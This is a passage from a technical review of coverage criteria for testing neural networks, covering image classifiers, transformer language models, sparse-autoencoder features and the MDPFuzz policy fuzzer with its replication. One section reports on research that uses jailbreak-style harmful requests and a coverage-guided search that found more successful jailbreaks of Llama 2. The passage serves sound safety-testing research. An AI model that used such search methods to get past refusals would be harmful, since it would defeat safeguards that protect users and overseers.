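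The retrained networks were less accurate than the originals on ordinary test images (p = 0.002), whether the extra training images came from DeepHunter or from gradient attacks. Tests that reveal genuine failures can therefore be poor training data.

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, tried the same idea on a network that draws boxes around people in crowded scenes. They transformed images and kept those on which the detector's precision fell sharply. In some runs they also required the transformed image to activate more neurons than the original did, or to push more neurons beyond their training range. Retraining with these images raised precision by an average of 26% to 64% relative to its starting value, depending on the type of robustness. They found no evidence that the coverage requirement contributed to the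 gain.

### Studies with positive results

Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, report by far the strongest correlations, between 0.90 and 1.00. To locate the neurons responsible for errors, they ranked the neurons in each layer by how suspicious they were, using formulas from ordinary debugging that compare failing and passing runs. They then altered correctly classified images by gradient ascent to activate the most suspicious neurons along a path through the layers.

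Their coverage measure is the share of the altered images that activate the suspicious path. They correlate it with a second quantity, which they describe as the share of all tests that failed. That description cannot be right, because the published values reach 100% in a setting where the network still classified 82% of the altered images correctly. The second quantity is most likely the share of failing tests that activated the path. If so, both quantities measure how often images activate the path, and they would correlate almost perfectly even if activation had no effect on failure.

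The correlation with the actual failure rate can be recalculated from the published accuracies. Each coefficient below covers nine combinations of network and number of suspicious neurons (three of each). All use the Tarantula ranking formula. DeepFault is an earlier tool that treats suspicious neurons individually, and NP-SBFL-MGA is the new method.

| Method | Dataset | Published correlation | Correlation with failure rate |
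|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFault | Handwritten digits | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| DeepFault | CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| NP-SBFL-MGA | Handwritten digits | 1.00 | −0.06 |
| NP-SBFL-MGA | CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

These figures are rough because each is based on nine points. They give some support to the idea on CIFAR-10 and none on handwritten digits. The comparison also covers different networks and settings, so even a reliable correlation would not show that test sets with higher path coverage find more failures in the same network. Separately, the method does cause many errors, and activating a suspicious path neuron by neuron usually lowered accuracy more than DeepFault did.

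There is better evidence that neuron path coverage correlates with failures. Xie and colleagues controlled for size by comparing test sets of the same size that contained different numbers of natural errors, meaning unaltered images that the network gets wrong. They report that the structural version of the criterion rises with the number of errors. Li and colleagues used the same notion of failure when they found no relation for older criteria.

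The difference may arise because path coverage compares an image with the typical paths of the class the network predicts, while neuron coverage ignores the predicted class. An image of a cat that the network classifies as a dog may activate neurons that few images of dogs activate, so it lands in a rarely filled bucket, which neuron coverage would miss. The evidence still needs independent replication. Also, sets built to contain different numbers of errors vary more than random sets do, which makes a correlation easier to detect.

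Xie and colleagues also found that the activation version of path coverage is lower for test sets where the model's predictions fall mostly in a few classes. This can help spot an unbalanced test set, but a balanced set does not necessarily contain more errors.

Input Distribution Coverage measures combinations of latent features without using the tested network. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) report that it detects variety in the features of test images and is more sensitive than earlier criteria to differences between test generators. These are desirable properties in a coverage measure, but they do not establish a correlation with failures.

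### How the definition of failure changes the result

Whether a test set with higher coverage finds more failures can depend on how failures are counted. Suppose one set contains ten misclassified images, all of them bold fives that the network classifies as sixes, and another set of the same size contains six misclassified images of five different kinds. The first set has more misclassified images, but the second has more clusters of similar ones. If the second set has higher coverage, then higher coverage goes with more failures when researchers count clusters, but with fewer when they count images.

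| Study | What differed | What counted as failure | Relation with coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Equal-sized sets of ordinary images | Misclassified images | None found |
| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | Random sets of equal size | Clusters of misclassified images | Weak, significant in 18 of 210 cases |
| Xie and colleagues | Equal-sized sets with different numbers of errors | Misclassified images | Positive for structural path coverage |
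| Dong and colleagues | Networks, with the same test set | Low robustness scores | Mostly none or weakly negative |
| Harel-Canada and colleagues | Reward for coverage during an attack | Misclassified attack images | Negative |
| Hashemifar and colleagues | Networks and numbers of suspicious neurons | Misclassified altered images | Mixed after recalculation |

Much of the evidence in favour of coverage comes from tests with adversarial images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that earlier studies found a positive correlation between coverage and failures when test sets included such images, but no significant one with natural images alone. An attack often pushes activations into unusual ranges, so adding attacked images to a test set raises both its coverage and its number of failures. To separate the two effects, a researcher could add images that are altered by the same amount but that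 the network still classifies correctly. If coverage rises just as much, the increase comes from the alteration and not from the error.

Li and colleagues argue that the same coverage criterion may be too coarse for finding adversarial images and too fine for finding natural errors. Adversarial images lie close to correctly classified images almost everywhere, so the two share cells. Natural errors are rare, so most cells contain none. Partition testing gains little from cells like these.

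Another way to measure test images is to count how many seeded faults they detect. In the 2026 experiment by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues described earlier, images that caused no new errors in the original network still detected nearly half of the faulty versions. A study that counted only misclassifications would have recorded those images as finding nothing.

Robustness scores are the furthest from testing because they describe a network without reference to any particular failure. Counting clusters is probably most useful for a developer who wants to find and fix distinct weaknesses, provided that the features used to form the clusters are independent of the score being studied.

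### Whether the generated images are still valid

Random sets of photographs avoid a problem that every generator has. When a program changes images to produce unusual activations, some of the images no longer have a correct label, so the network's output for them can't be judged right or wrong. This problem especially affects boundary coverage, because an image of pure noise can push many neurons outside the range of values they took during training.

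Vincenzo Riccio and Paolo Tonella (2023), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, had 220 people judge images from five generators on three classification tasks. The participants judged 84% of the images valid, meaning recognisable as belonging to the task. But some valid images had lost their original label. If a generator turns a five into a clear six, the image is valid but the reported failure is false. Automatic validity checks matched the participants' judgments in 78% of cases and did worse on images with richer detail.

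Even a small share of invalid images can distort a count of failures. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 generated images have changed so much that their original labels no longer apply, and the network classifies all 50 sensibly. The tool still counts them as failures because the outputs don't match the original labels. If the network also makes 50 real errors, the tool reports 100 failures, half of them false. If coverage guidance produces more of these invalid images, it will raise the failure count even if it finds no more real errors. DeepHunter's reported validity rate of up to 98% would reduce this problem, but that rate depends on the limits DeepHunter places on its transformations, and other tools have different limits.

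The method of Hashemifar and colleagues, which searches for particular activations, can change an image substantially. On handwritten digits, the largest change to a pixel was about 45 of 255 levels, compared with 25 for DeepFault. On photographs of facial expressions, it was 158 levels. The network misclassified about two thirds of those faces, but no people judged the images, so it is unclear how many still showed the original expression. On CIFAR-10, DeepFault's images also scored better on an automatic measure of naturalness.

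Pavlitskaya and colleagues rejected transformed images that had changed too much and tried again, giving up on an image after repeated attempts. This reduces false failures, but stricter limits also make real failures harder to trigger, since small changes are less likely to mislead the detector. A fair comparison between guided and unguided fuzzing should apply the same limits to both and have people check a sample of the failures from each.

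### From scoring test sets to guiding a search

Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that testers should not rely on current coverage criteria to guide testing. Their results justify this advice for choosing among existing test sets, but their experiments did not include generating new tests. Coverage could still guide a fuzzer well even if it correlates only weakly with failures across existing test sets.

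Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 images that the network classifies correctly. Ten of them activate rare neurons, and half of their mutants fail, compared with 1% of the mutants of the other 990. In a finished test set, the ten images raise coverage and contribute no failures, so the correlation is zero or slightly negative. But a fuzzer that mutates only those ten will find failures about 34 times as often as one that chooses images from the corpus at random. The ten images have the same role as "bi" in the two-branch program.

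A strong correlation would not settle the matter either, because the mutants of misclassified images might merely repeat the same error.

Random sets of photographs also span only a narrow range of coverage values, all typical of ordinary data. A fuzzer that runs for hours can reach values well beyond that range, where the correlation between coverage and failures may be stronger, weaker or mostly due to invalid images.

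Experiments that directly varied how coverage was used are more relevant to whether it can guide a fuzzer. Harel-Canada and colleagues added a reward for coverage to a search and found fewer failures, but that search could already follow a gradient. Yang and colleagues and Pavlitskaya and colleagues separated tests by coverage, but measured how much the tests improved retraining. None of them removed coverage from a fuzzer that mutates inputs at random and has no other signal, which is where coverage could help most.

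Correlation studies of neuron-based criteria on natural images give little reason to think that newly covered states contain more failures than others. If coverage guidance works in this setting, it is probably because mutating the inputs it keeps leads to failures.

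## Coverage criteria tested on transformer language models

Before applying any coverage criterion to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, a tester has to decide which activations to count. A transformer takes text of any length, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a separate set of activations for each one. An image classifier, by contrast, receives the same number of pixels every time and computes each activation once. Odena and Goodfellow could compare prompts directly because the small character-level model they fuzzed compressed each prompt into one internal memory of fixed size, which transformers lack.

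### Choosing layers and tokens

A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each vector separately. If h is the vector that enters a block, then

h′ = attention(h) + h
next h = feedforward(h′) + h′

A tester can record the output of either layer, values inside the layers, or h itself, in one block or in all of them. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) record values from both layers in every block, including those just before each layer's final multiplication. They leave out the numbers attention uses to calculate how much weight to give each token. If each recorded value counts as a neuron, BERT, a text classifier from 2018, has about 65,000 neurons, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has about 745,000.

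The tester must then reduce each neuron's values, one per token, to a single number. Suppose a neuron responds only to the names of medicines, and the tester counts it as covered above 0.75:

| Prompt | Activation at each token | Average | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this aspirin still good" | 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 3 | 0 |
| The same words in a 20-token prompt | 3 once, 0 elsewhere | 0.15 | 3 | 0 |
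| A prompt with a weak response throughout | 0.8 at every token | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Only the third prompt covers the neuron when coverage is based on average activation, although the neuron's activation peaks much higher on the first two. A single strong activation raises the average less in a longer prompt.

Taking the maximum avoids this but biases coverage towards long prompts. If each token has a 1% chance of activating a neuron, a 20-token prompt activates it 18% of the time and a 200-token prompt 87% of the time. A fair comparison would therefore need test sets with equal numbers of tokens as well as prompts.

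Another option is to use the activations at the last token of the prompt. In models that generate text, each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's activations depend on the whole prompt. The medicine neuron is inactive there, but attention may have passed the information to other neurons.

Ren and colleagues average over all tokens, which gives a stable result for text of any length. In most of their datasets, the mean text length is 20 to 40 words, so changing one word directly affects only a few percent of the average. The change can also affect other tokens through attention.

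### Errors compared with harmless edits

Ren and colleagues tested seven criteria on three types of transformer. Encoder-only models such as BERT read a text and classify it, decoder-only models such as Llama 2 generate text one token at a time, and encoder-decoder models such as T5 have separate parts for reading and generating.

They began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of the set. In one, small changes to letters or words left the model's prediction the same. In the other, they used attack programs that made similar changes until the prediction was wrong. Adding the error-causing texts to the originals raised almost every criterion, but adding the harmless ones raised it nearly as much. The table gives the increases in percentage points, with harmless edits first and errors second:

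| Criterion | Decoder-only | Encoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Boundary | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Strong activation | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| Causality-aware | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

(Causality-aware coverage is the share of connections between neurons whose effect a statistical test can detect in the test data.)

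The paper reports the average extra coverage from errors as 0.32% in its abstract and 0.28% in its results section. The published increases average 0.23 percentage points. In total across all settings, harmless edits produced 95% as much new coverage as errors did.

The small difference that remains is probably real, since it was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 settings where coverage could still change. The difference may partly reflect heavier editing, because an attack keeps changing a text until the model fails. The clearest exception is neuron coverage in decoder-only models, where errors added more than twice as much coverage as harmless edits.

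The large increases in boundary coverage may have an even simpler cause, which is that more texts were tested. If a tester measures each neuron's range on 5,000 texts and then runs 5,000 more from the same source, each neuron's highest value is equally likely to fall in either group. The new texts would therefore cover about 50% of the upper targets even if none of them were unusual. With 10,000 test texts, the figure is 67%. Boundary coverage in the classification experiments was 45% to 50% for the original texts and 62% to 70% after the error-causing texts were added, roughly as expected if the ranges came from about 5,000 texts and the new texts were ordinary.

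The studies of adversarial images lacked this control, which explains why they could find higher coverage whenever they added attacked inputs. However, Ren and colleagues tested only coverage averaged over tokens. Errors that depend on a strong response to one word might stand out more under the maximum, which they did not test. They suggest trying particular tokens or layers, and the attention values they left out. *LeCov* (2024) had already proposed criteria based on neurons, attention and the model's uncertainty.

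### Variety in a test set

The criteria were better at measuring how varied a test set was. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with 5,000 slightly altered copies of a small subset, and with a larger set of such copies. They expected the originals to score highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. This order held in 26 of 33 classification settings, compared with the five or six expected from random scores, and in 18 of 22 translation and summarisation settings. Most of the exceptions came from neuron coverage at low thresholds, which was already close to 100%, and from NLC, which can fall when tests are added and can vary with the order of the tests.

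Part of this success is automatic, because a larger set of copies will nearly always cover more than a smaller set made in the same way. Only the comparison with the originals tests sensitivity to variety. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues objected to fixing such a ranking in advance for images, and their objection applies here too.

A second experiment compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 settings. For Llama 2, boundary coverage was 31% for the first set, 33% for the second and 45% for the third, so adding a second class raised coverage far more than doubling the number of texts did.

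A tester with labelled data can count the classes directly. Coverage would be more useful for choosing which unlabelled texts to label, as Ren and colleagues suggest.

### Coverage as a guide for changing text

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a fuzzer. Starting from 1,000 texts, they generated 10,000 mutants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided versions kept a mutant for further mutation if it raised coverage. They counted a mutant as adversarial if it changed the model's prediction, assuming that its meaning had stayed the same. For translation and summarisation, they measured the fall in BLEU, which scores how closely the output matches a reference text.

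| Guidance | Adversarial mutants out of 10,000 | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | −7.1% |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | −7.6% |
| Boundary | 1,815 | −7.9% |
| Strong activation | 1,801 | −7.6% |
| All three | 2,045 | −10.7% |

Using all three criteria raised the share of adversarial mutants from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. That is 29% more adversarial mutants from the same number of tests. The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, which matches none of these results. Neuron coverage alone added 15 adversarial mutants, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

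Ren and colleagues describe the baseline as random mutation of the initial dataset, so, as in the TensorFuzz experiments, only the guided fuzzer clearly mutated its own mutants. After several rounds of synonyms and repetitions, a text is more likely to change the prediction, but its meaning is also more likely to have changed. The pattern in the table is consistent with repeated mutation causing the gains. Neuron coverage is often nearly saturated, so a fuzzer guided by it stores few mutants, and this guidance gained almost nothing. The largest gain came from accepting a rise in any of three criteria, which lets the fuzzer store the most mutants.

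The throughput condition is also hard to check, because Ren and colleagues list about 265 seconds for the combined guidance on classification but no time for the baseline. If the 265 seconds are the extra time for coverage, guidance would find failures faster only if unguided mutation took more than 15 minutes per 10,000 mutants. That seems long for short texts on a model the size of BERT.

The results were similar for models from 110 million to 7 billion parameters, which is some reason to expect them to generalise. But BERT (2018), T5 (2019) and Llama 2 (2023) are small and old compared with the language models of 2026.

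### Paraphrases and harmful requests

A chatbot has no fixed list of answers, so a coverage test needs another way to decide which inputs count as new. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, proposed that a good criterion should mostly ignore paraphrases, since "What is the capital of France?" and "Name the capital city of France" test the same thing. They also proposed that it should respond to requests that make a model produce harmful text.

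They started with 1,500 ordinary queries and measured how much coverage grew when they added 500 queries of another kind. One set contained paraphrases of ordinary queries, which they checked by hand for similar answers. Another contained plainly harmful requests, and a third contained harmful requests that someone had reworked to get past a model's refusals. They recorded activations at the last token of each query in four models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. The average growth in the attention layers was:

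| Criterion | Paraphrases | Harmful requests | Reworked harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.16% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k | 7.5% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Top-k patterns | 33.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% |
| TensorFuzz measure | 24.09% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 1.7% | 44.0% |

Adding 500 queries to 1,500 makes the set 33% larger, so 33% growth in top-k patterns means practically every query produced its own pattern. The TensorFuzz measure has the same problem in some models. In Gemma 2, the largest model, the 1,500 ordinary queries produced 65,116 stored vectors out of a possible 69,000 (one per query in each of 46 blocks). Paraphrases then raised the count by 31% and reworked requests by 32%. The distance setting was too small to distinguish between kinds of query, even though Zhou and colleagues had raised it from 5 for the smallest model to 1,000 for this one.

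The gap between 3.16% and 24.09% therefore depends partly on a setting and partly on how close each criterion is to saturation. In another comparison, Zhou and colleagues kept the total at 1,500 queries but made 500 of them paraphrases. Neuron coverage fell by 4.0% and the TensorFuzz measure by 5.6%, so the two were about equally sensitive to the lost variety when the number of queries was fixed. Ignoring every paraphrase isn't ideal for a fuzzer, because a model may answer one wording correctly and another wrongly.

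Neuron coverage separated the kinds of query better in attention layers than in feed-forward layers, and for Llama 2 and Gemma 2 the separation was best in the middle blocks. In the three larger models, the differences between kinds of query shrank as the model generated its answer, so the last token of the query was the best place to measure coverage.

Reworked requests also differ from ordinary ones in wording and structure, and this alone could raise coverage. Two of the four models had no safety training, so they had no trained refusals to get past, yet their coverage also rose. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that unusual templates may be the reason. Comparing reworked requests that succeeded with similar ones that failed would provide the kind of control Ren and colleagues used.

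Zhou and colleagues ran one small test comparing two versions of a search that differed only in their selection rule. Both versions started from five harmful queries and generated ten variants of each per round. One continued from the variant that added the most coverage, and the other from a random variant. By the fifth round, the coverage-guided version had 32 successes against Llama 2, compared with 12 for the random version.

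This is a fairer comparison than the one with mutated texts, because both versions built on their own variants. But the guided version already led by 6 to 2 in the first round, before coverage had selected anything, so that lead must be due to chance. It could carry over into later rounds, since variants of a successful query may also succeed. The experiment needs many more starting queries and repeated runs.

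### Features from sparse autoencoders

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so knowing that a test set missed neuron 4,012 doesn't help anyone write the missing test. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) defines it by two steps, where h is the activation vector and z the list of features:

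z = f(W_e h + b_e)
ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d)

The first step encodes h as z, and the second reconstructs it as ĥ. Training commonly minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises activating many features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4. They also discuss dead features, which never activate, so no test could cover them.

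The simplest coverage criterion is the share of features that at least one test activates. The features' labels make a gap easier to interpret, and the calculation adds little time. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, estimate that it takes about one extra matrix multiplication at one layer. They averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of each question in ten benchmarks and found 314 features that were missing from all ten for a version of Llama 3.1. One of the least covered features concerned keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for roleplay. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) similarly uses features to detect benchmarks that overlap or contain redundant questions.

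Bohacek and colleagues also connect individual features with poor answers. For each feature, they average the model's scores on a benchmark, giving more weight to questions that activate the feature strongly. For example, a feature with activation 0.9 on a question the model gets wrong and 0.1 on one it gets right has a score of 0.1. The method recovered known weaknesses, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. But a feature that no benchmark question activates has no score, so the method cannot show whether the model would fail on questions that do activate it.

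Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, measured the share of task-relevant features that a training set activates, using each feature's maximum activation over tokens. Across training sets for detecting toxic text, this share had a correlation of 0.95 with the model's performance after training, the strongest in these studies. Performance also rose with coverage when they held the number of generated examples at 200, so size does not explain the whole effect. This is good evidence that feature coverage helps choose training examples. Finding a trained model's failures is a different task, and none of these studies compares the failures found by equal-sized test sets with different feature coverage, or runs a fuzzer with and without feature coverage as guidance.

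A single feature can also respond to subjects its label doesn't suggest, and the share of features covered can vary with the autoencoder's size. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (Joshi, Cintas and Speakman, 2026) reports one feature that activates on fish-spawning areas, transmission lines and alimony payments. A test about alimony would cover this feature but leave the other two subjects untested. The paper also reports that, for the same language model, reference text activated 72% of the features in an autoencoder with about 32,000 features and 39% in one with about 128,000, which is about twice as many features.

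Retraining an autoencoder also changes the units. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. It also cites later work that found that the unstable features carry little information and that the full sets of features span similar spaces. A coverage score may therefore be fairly stable while the list of missing features changes from one autoencoder to the next.

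### When the model is closed

All of these measurements require access to a model's activations. A company's online service usually gives users only the model's text, and sometimes token probabilities. The company can measure internal coverage, but outside testers have to rely on inputs and outputs. They can count topics, kinds of request, refusals and different answers to the same question, or use token probabilities to look for uncertain answers.

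They can also run the same prompts through an open model and measure coverage there. Bohacek and colleagues suggest borrowing another model's autoencoder in this way, and found that coverage of the ten benchmarks was similarly skewed with an autoencoder built for Gemma 2. Li and colleagues found that examples chosen to fill gaps in Llama's features improved a Qwen model more than examples chosen to fill gaps in Qwen's own, which is some evidence that features transfer between models.

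Coverage measured on another model can reveal that a set of prompts for a closed model misses a topic, but it cannot reveal that two similar prompts put the closed model into different internal states. A fuzzer guided by this coverage would therefore discard the second prompt even if that prompt brought the closed model closer to a failure.

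## Removing the coverage term from a policy fuzzer: MDPFuzz and its replication

The most direct way to test whether coverage helps a fuzzer is an ablation: run the same fuzzer with and without the coverage signal. Two groups have done this for MDPFuzz, a fuzzer for trained agents, and they disagree. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) reported in *MDPFuzz* that coverage guidance led to many more crashes. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) found in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* that the fuzzer usually did as well or better without it.

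### How MDPFuzz chooses and keeps tests

MDPFuzz uses only the states the agent passes through and the total reward of each run, so it needs no access to the agent's network. It mutates only the initial state, because changing a later one (for example, moving a car sideways in the middle of a drive) would produce a trajectory that could not occur.

A failure is a crash, such as a collision or a fall. Pang and colleagues argue that a strange decision should not count as a failure by itself, because agents often recover. They forced a driving agent to steer fully left or right in randomly chosen frames of 1,000 ten-second drives. Doing this in 1% of the frames caused no collisions, and doing it in half of them caused collisions in only 11.5% of drives.

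The fuzzer first spends two hours sampling random initial states to build its corpus. It runs each one twice, the second time with a small random change Δ, and calculates a sensitivity from the two total rewards:

sensitivity = |r − r_Δ| / ‖Δ‖

If a change of size 0.1 lowers the reward from 50 to 45, the sensitivity is 50. A high value suggests that mutating this state will lead to varied behaviour.

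The main loop then runs for 12 hours:

1. MDPFuzz picks an initial state from the corpus with probability proportional to its sensitivity.
2. It makes a small random change to that state, within legal limits.
3. It runs the agent from the mutant and records the reward and the trajectory.
4. It estimates the density of the trajectory, which is low if earlier trajectories were different.
5. If the agent crashed, MDPFuzz saves the mutant as a failure. Otherwise it adds the mutant to the corpus if the reward is lower than the parent's or the density is below a threshold τ.
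6. It measures the sensitivity of each mutant it adds, which takes another run.

The ablated version skips the density calculation and keeps a mutant only if the reward falls. A low reward often means that the agent came close to failing, so reward still guides the search. The ablation tests whether coverage adds anything to that guidance.

### The density of a trajectory

In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. For an agent with a fixed policy, the density of a whole trajectory is therefore the density of its first state multiplied by the density of each later state given the one before it:

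p(s₀, …, s_M) = p(s₀) × ∏ p(s_t, s_{t+1}) / p(s_t), for t = 0 to M − 1

MDPFuzz estimates these densities with two Gaussian mixture models, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of K bell-shaped clusters:

p(x) = φ₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + φ_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K)

Each cluster has a weight φ, a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and Pang and colleagues use K = 10 clusters. In their driving experiment, a trajectory had 100 states of 17 numbers each. The two mixtures therefore have 17 and 34 dimensions, whereas a model of the entire trajectory would have 1,700.

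Each time MDPFuzz finds a low-density trajectory, it updates the running averages that it uses to calculate the clusters. In an example from Pang and colleagues, τ is 0.01 and a new trajectory has a density of 0.008. Because this density is below τ, the fuzzer keeps the trajectory's initial state and updates the mixtures. The update raises the density there to 0.048, so the fuzzer will discard similar trajectories from then on unless they lower the reward.

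The density calculation is faster than comparing each new trajectory with every stored one. In the driving task, the comparison took 54 seconds with 1,000 stored trajectories and 157 seconds with 3,000, while the density calculation took 0.25 seconds regardless of how many trajectories came before.

The running averages also give less weight to earlier trajectories over time. Each state in a new trajectory multiplies the old averages by 1 − γ before adding its own contribution, and Pang and colleagues set γ to 0.01. One trajectory of 100 states shrinks the earlier contributions to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of their previous size, and five shrink them to less than 1%. A trajectory can therefore look new merely because the fuzzer last ran a similar one several updates ago.

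### Why a threshold on this density is unstable

A long product magnifies small differences. BipedalWalker runs last up to 300 steps, and over 300 steps, factors of 1.1 multiply to about 10¹² and factors of 0.9 to about 10⁻¹⁴. In double-precision arithmetic, such a product overflows to infinity if the factors average more than about 11 and rounds to zero if they average less than about 0.08.

The choice of τ then hardly matters. Leaving aside the initial state, a 300-step trajectory falls below τ = 0.01 if the geometric mean of its factors is below 0.985. Increasing τ to 1 raises that limit only to 1. Most trajectories will be far from both limits, so the fuzzer treats them the same under either setting.

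The units of measurement matter far more. Densities, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1 and change with the scale of the variables. Doubling all 17 numbers in each of the 100 driving states, as a change from metres to half-metres would, divides the trajectory's density by 2¹⁷⁰⁰, or about 10⁵¹². This could change every trajectory from familiar to new even though the agent behaves the same way.

Averaging the logarithms of the factors would keep the values in a manageable range and make trajectories of different lengths comparable. The tester would still have to choose a threshold suited to the units.

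### The original results

Pang and colleagues tested five models. Two drove cars in CARLA, one trained by reinforcement learning and one by imitating an expert. The others were ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that steer aircraft away from collisions, the BipedalWalker robot, and a team of agents in Coop Navi that must reach landmarks without bumping into each other. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, later ran MDPFuzz on the same models and averaged five runs:

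| Model | Mutants in 12 hours, original study | Crashes, original study | Crashes, He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 3,587 | 164 | 120 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 3,160 | 89 | 86 |
| ACAS Xu | 161,628 | 136 | 183 |
| Coop Navi | 530,805 | 80 | 52 |
| BipedalWalker | 6,695 | 129 | 126 |

The crash counts are similar enough to show that MDPFuzz finds crashes. The crashes were also useful for repairing the ACAS Xu networks. After Pang and colleagues retrained the networks on hand-corrected versions of the crashes, a new run found 29 crashes instead of 139, and the average reward on 3,000 ordinary starts did not fall.

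These results do not depend on the density term, which Pang and colleagues tested separately. They ran MDPFuzz for 12 hours with and without density guidance, starting from the same corpus, and report that it found far fewer crashes without the guidance. On ACAS Xu, the two versions were close for the first four hours. The version without guidance then found almost nothing new and soon stopped because it had run out of seeds, while the full version found 37 more crashes in the remaining eight hours. It is unclear how the unguided version could run out of seeds, since the published algorithm never removes one from the corpus.

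Pang and colleagues also plotted the trajectories that each version covered in CARLA, and those of the full version spread over a larger area. But they drew the plots from the same mixture models that guide the search. A fuzzer that keeps trajectories with low density under its model will spread that model out, whether or not those trajectories bring the fuzzer closer to finding a crash.

MDPFuzz also reports that, in all five models, neuron activations during crashing runs were clearly different from those during normal runs and runs from randomly mutated starts. This doesn't necessarily mean that coverage helped find the crashes. A car about to hit a fence is in an unusual situation, so its network would probably respond unusually even if the fuzzer had found the crash by luck.

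### Running the original code again

Mazouni and Gotlieb began with the code that Pang and colleagues had released. They found several bugs:

- In Coop Navi, the corpus stored references to live simulator states instead of copies. As each run proceeded, the stored initial state turned into the final one, so mutants often started from a situation that was already over.
- Also in Coop Navi, the code calculated the small change for the sensitivity measurement but never applied it. Without the other bug, both runs would have been identical and every sensitivity would have been zero.
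- In BipedalWalker, someone had disabled the check that a mutant differs from its parent. About 20% of mutations changed nothing.

The code also departed from the published algorithm by capping every factor in the density formula at 1, apparently because Pang and colleagues treated densities as probabilities. The cap can change whether a trajectory counts as new. If 150 factors of 1.1 alternate with 150 factors of 0.9, the full product is 0.22, well above the threshold. With the cap, the product is about 10⁻⁷, so the trajectory counts as new.

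The code also updated the pair mixture with only 10% of the states in a trajectory, and the single-state mixture with only the initial state. But the formula divides by the single-state density at every step, including at states far from any starting position. Pang and colleagues said by email that using fewer states was a good trade-off between efficiency and accuracy, and that the mixtures were not powerful enough to model long sequences.

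The ablated version was missing for every environment except BipedalWalker, where the code calculated the density but didn't use it. Pang and colleagues suggested creating the missing baselines the same way, by changing only the condition for keeping a mutant. Such a baseline spends as much time on coverage as the full fuzzer without benefiting from it. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original study used baselines like this, so they removed the density calculation from theirs.

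Each version ran three times, for 12 hours in most environments and 24 in CARLA. With the bugs fixed, the version without the coverage term found more crashes in ACAS Xu, BipedalWalker and Coop Navi, and was ahead from the start. In those three environments, it needed less than six hours to run as many tests as the full version ran in 12. The full version did better only in CARLA.

With the storage bug left in, however, MDPFuzz also won in Coop Navi, as it had in the original study. Mazouni and Gotlieb take this as a sign that the bug was present in Pang and colleagues' experiments. The BipedalWalker bug did not change the outcome.

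### A new implementation with equal numbers of tests

The ablated version might have done better in these runs only because it ran more tests. To separate speed from guidance, Mazouni and Gotlieb reimplemented both versions from the published algorithm, without the cap or the partial updates, and gave each the same budget of 5,000 tests, including those used to build the corpus. They also added random testing, which the original study lacked, and three environments: Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the Lunar Lander and Taxi tasks described earlier. They ran each experiment five times, or three times in CARLA.

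| Environment | Original code after fixes, equal time | New code, equal tests |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Ablated version ahead | Ablated version found 175% more failures |
| CARLA | MDPFuzz ahead | Ablated version found 33% more failures |
| BipedalWalker | Ablated version ahead | No clear difference |
| Coop Navi | Ablated version ahead | No clear difference |
| Cart Pole | Not tested | No clear difference |
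| Taxi | Not tested | No clear difference |
| Lunar Lander | Not tested | No clear difference |

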